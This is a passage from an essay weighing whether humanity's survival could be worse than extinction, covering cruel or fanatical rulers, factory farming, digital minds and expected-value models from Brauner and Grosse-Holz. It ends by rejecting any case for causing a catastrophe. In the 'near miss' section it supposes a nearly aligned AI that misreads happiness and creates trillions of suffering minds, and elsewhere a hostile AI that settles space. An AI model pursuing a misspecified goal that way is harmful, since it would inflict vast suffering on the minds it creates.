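The most obvious way survival could be worse than extinction is for a cruel person to gain permanent power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) note that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They warn that such a person could do far more damage with advanced AI or whole brain emulation, which would run a copy of someone's mind on a computer. Unlike a tyrant's past victims, a copied mind might be unable to die.

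Keeping malevolent people out of power would not be enough, because a fanatic need not be malevolent and can be kind to friends and willing to die for the cause. Ideological fanatics are certain that they are right, divide humanity into the righteous and the wicked, and accept any means of winning. A ruler who tortures people to get confessions can stop once all resistance has ended, but one who believes that traitors or heretics deserve to suffer has a reason to continue, and may count everyone who disagrees as a traitor.

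Dividing power limits how much a cruel ruler can control but creates more places where one could arise. If space were divided into 100 independent regions, each with a 1% chance of falling to a cruel ruler, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would fall. The cruelty in that region could outweigh the good in the other 99 if it was intense enough and nobody could stop it.

A nearly aligned AI could also cause vast suffering, an outcome the website Reducing Suffering calls a "near miss". An AI whose goals had nothing to do with people might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create minds. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible, but working from a faulty definition of happiness, might create trillions of minds that suffer. Some safety research could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely before it made them less likely. Reducing Suffering compares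 this pattern to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases.

Suppose that an AI with unrelated goals would cause 1 unit of suffering, a near miss 10 units and a fully aligned AI none. Without safety research, the chances of these outcomes might be 90%, 5% and 5%, which gives 1.4 units of expected suffering. A moderate amount of research might change the chances to 60%, 20% and 20%, raising expected suffering to 2.6 units. Much more research might change them to 20%, 10% and 70%, lowering expected suffering to 1.2 units. The risk from near misses is a reason to work on AI that people can correct after a mistake, and to avoid giving an early system a complete and unchangeable set of values.

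The third way is for people to cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing something else, without malice or a technical mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every person alive. They think the average animal on a factory farm probably has a life not worth living, although people built these farms only to produce cheap meat. A spacefaring civilization might treat digital workers the same way if those workers could feel and nobody protected them.

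Whether spreading today's mixture of people, farms and wildlife would be good depends heavily on how much animals count. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough model, the result is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts as a ten-thousandth of a person by the first method and a hundredth by the second, so a thousand such animals count as a tenth of a person by the first and ten people by the second.

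Digital minds might have better lives than animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure partly because one injury can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance. If they could remove most suffering from digital workers without making them much less productive, even slight concern for the workers might make a large difference.

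### Whether preventing extinction does good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction have positive expected value on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They begin by noting that powerful beings in the future might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about unrelated things, or want the opposite of what those values favor. The last seems unlikely, since even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would not be opposed to happiness.

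People who value happiness will create it deliberately, whereas most suffering will be a side effect. Deliberate effort is a much more efficient way to produce either, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect good futures to contain more good than bad futures contain bad. Suppose 20% of futures belong to people who share our values and are worth 100 each, 79% belong to indifferent beings and are worth −5 each, and 1% belong to hostile beings and are worth −100 each. The average future is then worth about 15.

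A critic can accept these probabilities and still reject the conclusion. A very good life may need freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else together, while intense pain is enough to make a life terrible. If well-meaning people usually missed some of the things a very good life needs, their futures might be worth only 20 on average, and the overall average would fall to about −1. Good intentions can also have harmful side effects. People who love nature might fill new planets with wild animals, most of which would starve or be eaten soon after birth.

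#### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly assume that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. This leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any world of perfectly happy people, total utilitarianism implies that a world where a larger number of people experience nothing but agony would be better, provided it also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living.

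Some people think no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. They might refuse a week of the most severe torture in exchange for a million blissful years. A utilitarian can reply that people often accept tiny risks of terrible suffering for small benefits, such as when they walk to a shop in a city where kidnappers occasionally torture someone. If nothing could make up for torture, the walk would never be worth it. The usual answer is that intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, but so are intuitions about a million years of bliss, so the dispute remains unresolved.

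#### What would happen without humanity

Pessimists about humanity's future may still have reason to prevent extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that any aliens or other species that settled space in humanity's place would share fewer of our values. But this argument requires the replacement to be both likely and much worse. If another civilization has a 25% chance of taking humanity's place, it would have to be more than four times as bad as ours for human survival to be the lesser evil. It would also start later and reach less of space. The argument is much stronger for extinction caused by a hostile AI, because the AI would probably settle space itself.

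Future people might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe is full of beings that matter morally, and that in that case a quarter of altruistic effort would go towards reducing their suffering. The expected share is therefore 5% of altruistic effort. They also guess that people will put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into cruel ones. On these figures, humanity would relieve twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused.

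At a ratio of 20 to 1, humanity would cause as much suffering as it prevented, and at 10 to 1, twice as much. The calculation leaves out suffering that people cause by accident, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume would cancel out on average. Since these figures are guesses, they show only that human survival could reduce suffering.

The rest of the case depends on the side effects already described, more peace and fewer smaller catastrophes, which most people can welcome whatever they think of happiness and suffering. But anyone who cares mainly about peace could promote it directly, and preventing a catastrophe also makes humanity more likely to settle space, with the dangers that brings.

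Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that preventing extinction may be roughly neutral for someone whose moral views are strongly suffering-focused, unusual and very settled. They quote three writers who agree that it is unclear whether such work is good or bad from a purely suffering-focused perspective. One is Lukas Gloor, who writes about "downside-focused" views, on which preventing very bad futures matters more in practice than creating very good ones. He tentatively thinks the work's benefits for peace and stability do not fully make up for making vast future suffering possible. He makes an exception for work on aligning AI, which could prevent some of that suffering.

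### Whether survivors could decide later

People who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good might still want humanity to survive because survival has option value. Later generations can learn more and decide not to expand, whereas extinction cannot be reversed.

It works only if those later generations make better decisions than we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think those generations would need good values, a good understanding of what space settlement would be like, and the willingness to give up its economic benefits. They would also have to cooperate well enough to stop anyone from leaving, because one group of settlers could start an expansion.

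The people most likely to meet these conditions need the option least. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented values for space settlement. They assume that the people in charge may be either indifferent or good, and that after reflection we may hold either a suffering-focused or a balanced view.

| | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
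| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the option raises the average by 2.5, from −3.75 to −1.25, but does not change the case worth −100. In a separate model, in which the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option's value at 0.07.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same objection about dystopias. Their inhabitants would probably have neither the power nor the motivation to stop the suffering. If they did, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" Trammell's selection argument strengthens the objection, because if rescued worlds tend to be badly run, their people will be especially unlikely to use the option well.

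The essay also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who points out that settlers might leave before people have finished thinking about what they value. The distances between their new civilizations would then make it hard to coordinate. One commenter doubts that a human civilization would choose well even after long reflection, since people might decide that severe punishment is just or that great happiness is worth any amount of suffering.

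Survival still has some option value. Gloor accepts that later generations will know more about the universe and may still have some risks to reduce. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the option is worth more to someone who trusts future people but is unsure which moral view is right, and little to someone who fears that future people will not care. Its value also depends on how humanity survives. If separate states survive by treaty, they can reconsider the treaty later, but if a permanent ruler saves everyone, only the ruler can change course.

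### Two policies and four moral views

In a hypothetical case, humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction and two policies could reduce it. Central control would cut the risk to 10%, and coordination would cut it to 18%. A good future would contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, while a cruel one would contain 100 units of suffering and no happiness. Without either policy, a surviving world would have a 2% chance of becoming cruel. Central control would raise that chance to 3%, and coordination would lower it to 1%.

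| | Chance of extinction | Chance of a cruel future | Expected suffering | Expected happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 20% | 1.6% | 5.5 | 72.9 |
| Central control | 10% | 2.7% | 7.1 | 80.2 |
| Coordination | 18% | 0.8% | 4.9 | 76.3 |

On these figures, a total utilitarian should choose central control. Someone who cares only about suffering should choose coordination, and would prefer neither policy to central control. Someone who cares about both should also choose coordination if they give suffering more than about 2.8 times the weight of happiness.

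Person-affecting views give most weight to people who will exist whatever we do, including the eight billion alive today. If the extinction would happen within their lifetimes, central control would save 800 million of them on average, and coordination would save 160 million. But they would also have to live under the policy, and if central control made their remaining lives more than about 9% worse, coordination would be better for them. Many people with person-affecting views also think it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones, so for the distant future they have much the same reason to fear central control as someone who cares only about suffering.

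On a rights-based view, governments may not spy on innocent people, imprison them without trial or rule them permanently without their consent just because the total benefit would be greater. Coordination among governments that respect their citizens' rights raises few of these problems. Central control might be acceptable as a temporary emergency measure, since people also have a right to protection from attack, but it would need strict limits and a way for the public to end it. Defenders of rights disagree about whether preventing extinction would justify more serious violations.

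These verdicts also depend on facts. If central control raised the chance of cruelty to 6% instead of 3%, its total would fall to 75.0, and a total utilitarian should choose coordination too. The same would be true if a cruel future contained five times as much suffering. If coordination left the chance of cruelty at 2%, expected suffering would rise slightly, to about 5.7, because more worlds would survive. Someone who cared only about suffering would then choose neither policy.

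Two people who disagree about central control may have the same values but different beliefs about how often rulers become cruel, and evidence about past regimes could help them agree. Evidence cannot settle questions of value, such as how much happiness it takes to make up for an hour of agony, whether it is good to create a happy person, or when a government may violate someone's rights. Disagreements about animals and digital minds often involve both facts and values, since people may differ about whether a fish feels pain and about how much its pain matters.

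On the original figures, coordination is better than adopting neither policy by both measures in the table. It is also the easiest to reconcile with people's rights. People who disagree about the value of the future could therefore all support it, if it does make cruelty less likely.

### Why this does not justify a catastrophe

None of these arguments gives anyone a reason to cause a catastrophe or welcome one. The essay on option value says that people should try to improve the future that follows survival and not consider increasing the risk of extinction.

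Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the suffering-focused writers David Pearce and Brian Tomasik. Pearce, a philosopher, does not think it "ethically fruitful to contemplate destroying human civilisation". He points out that only humans or their successors could ever end the suffering of wild animals. Tomasik no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI, and instead recommends projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

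An attempt to end humanity would also probably fail to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than extinction. The survivors might be poorer, more violent and more willing to accept a tyrant, which would make the worst futures more likely. Nobody can be sure that suffering-focused ethics is right, or that the future will be bad, so anyone who acted on those beliefs would be relying on a guess to justify killing billions of people who want to live.

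Reducing suffering also requires help from people with other values, and few of them would cooperate with a movement that hoped for their deaths. Almost everyone opposes torture, cruel rulers and the mistreatment of minds that can feel, so people who disagree about extinction can still work together to prevent these things.
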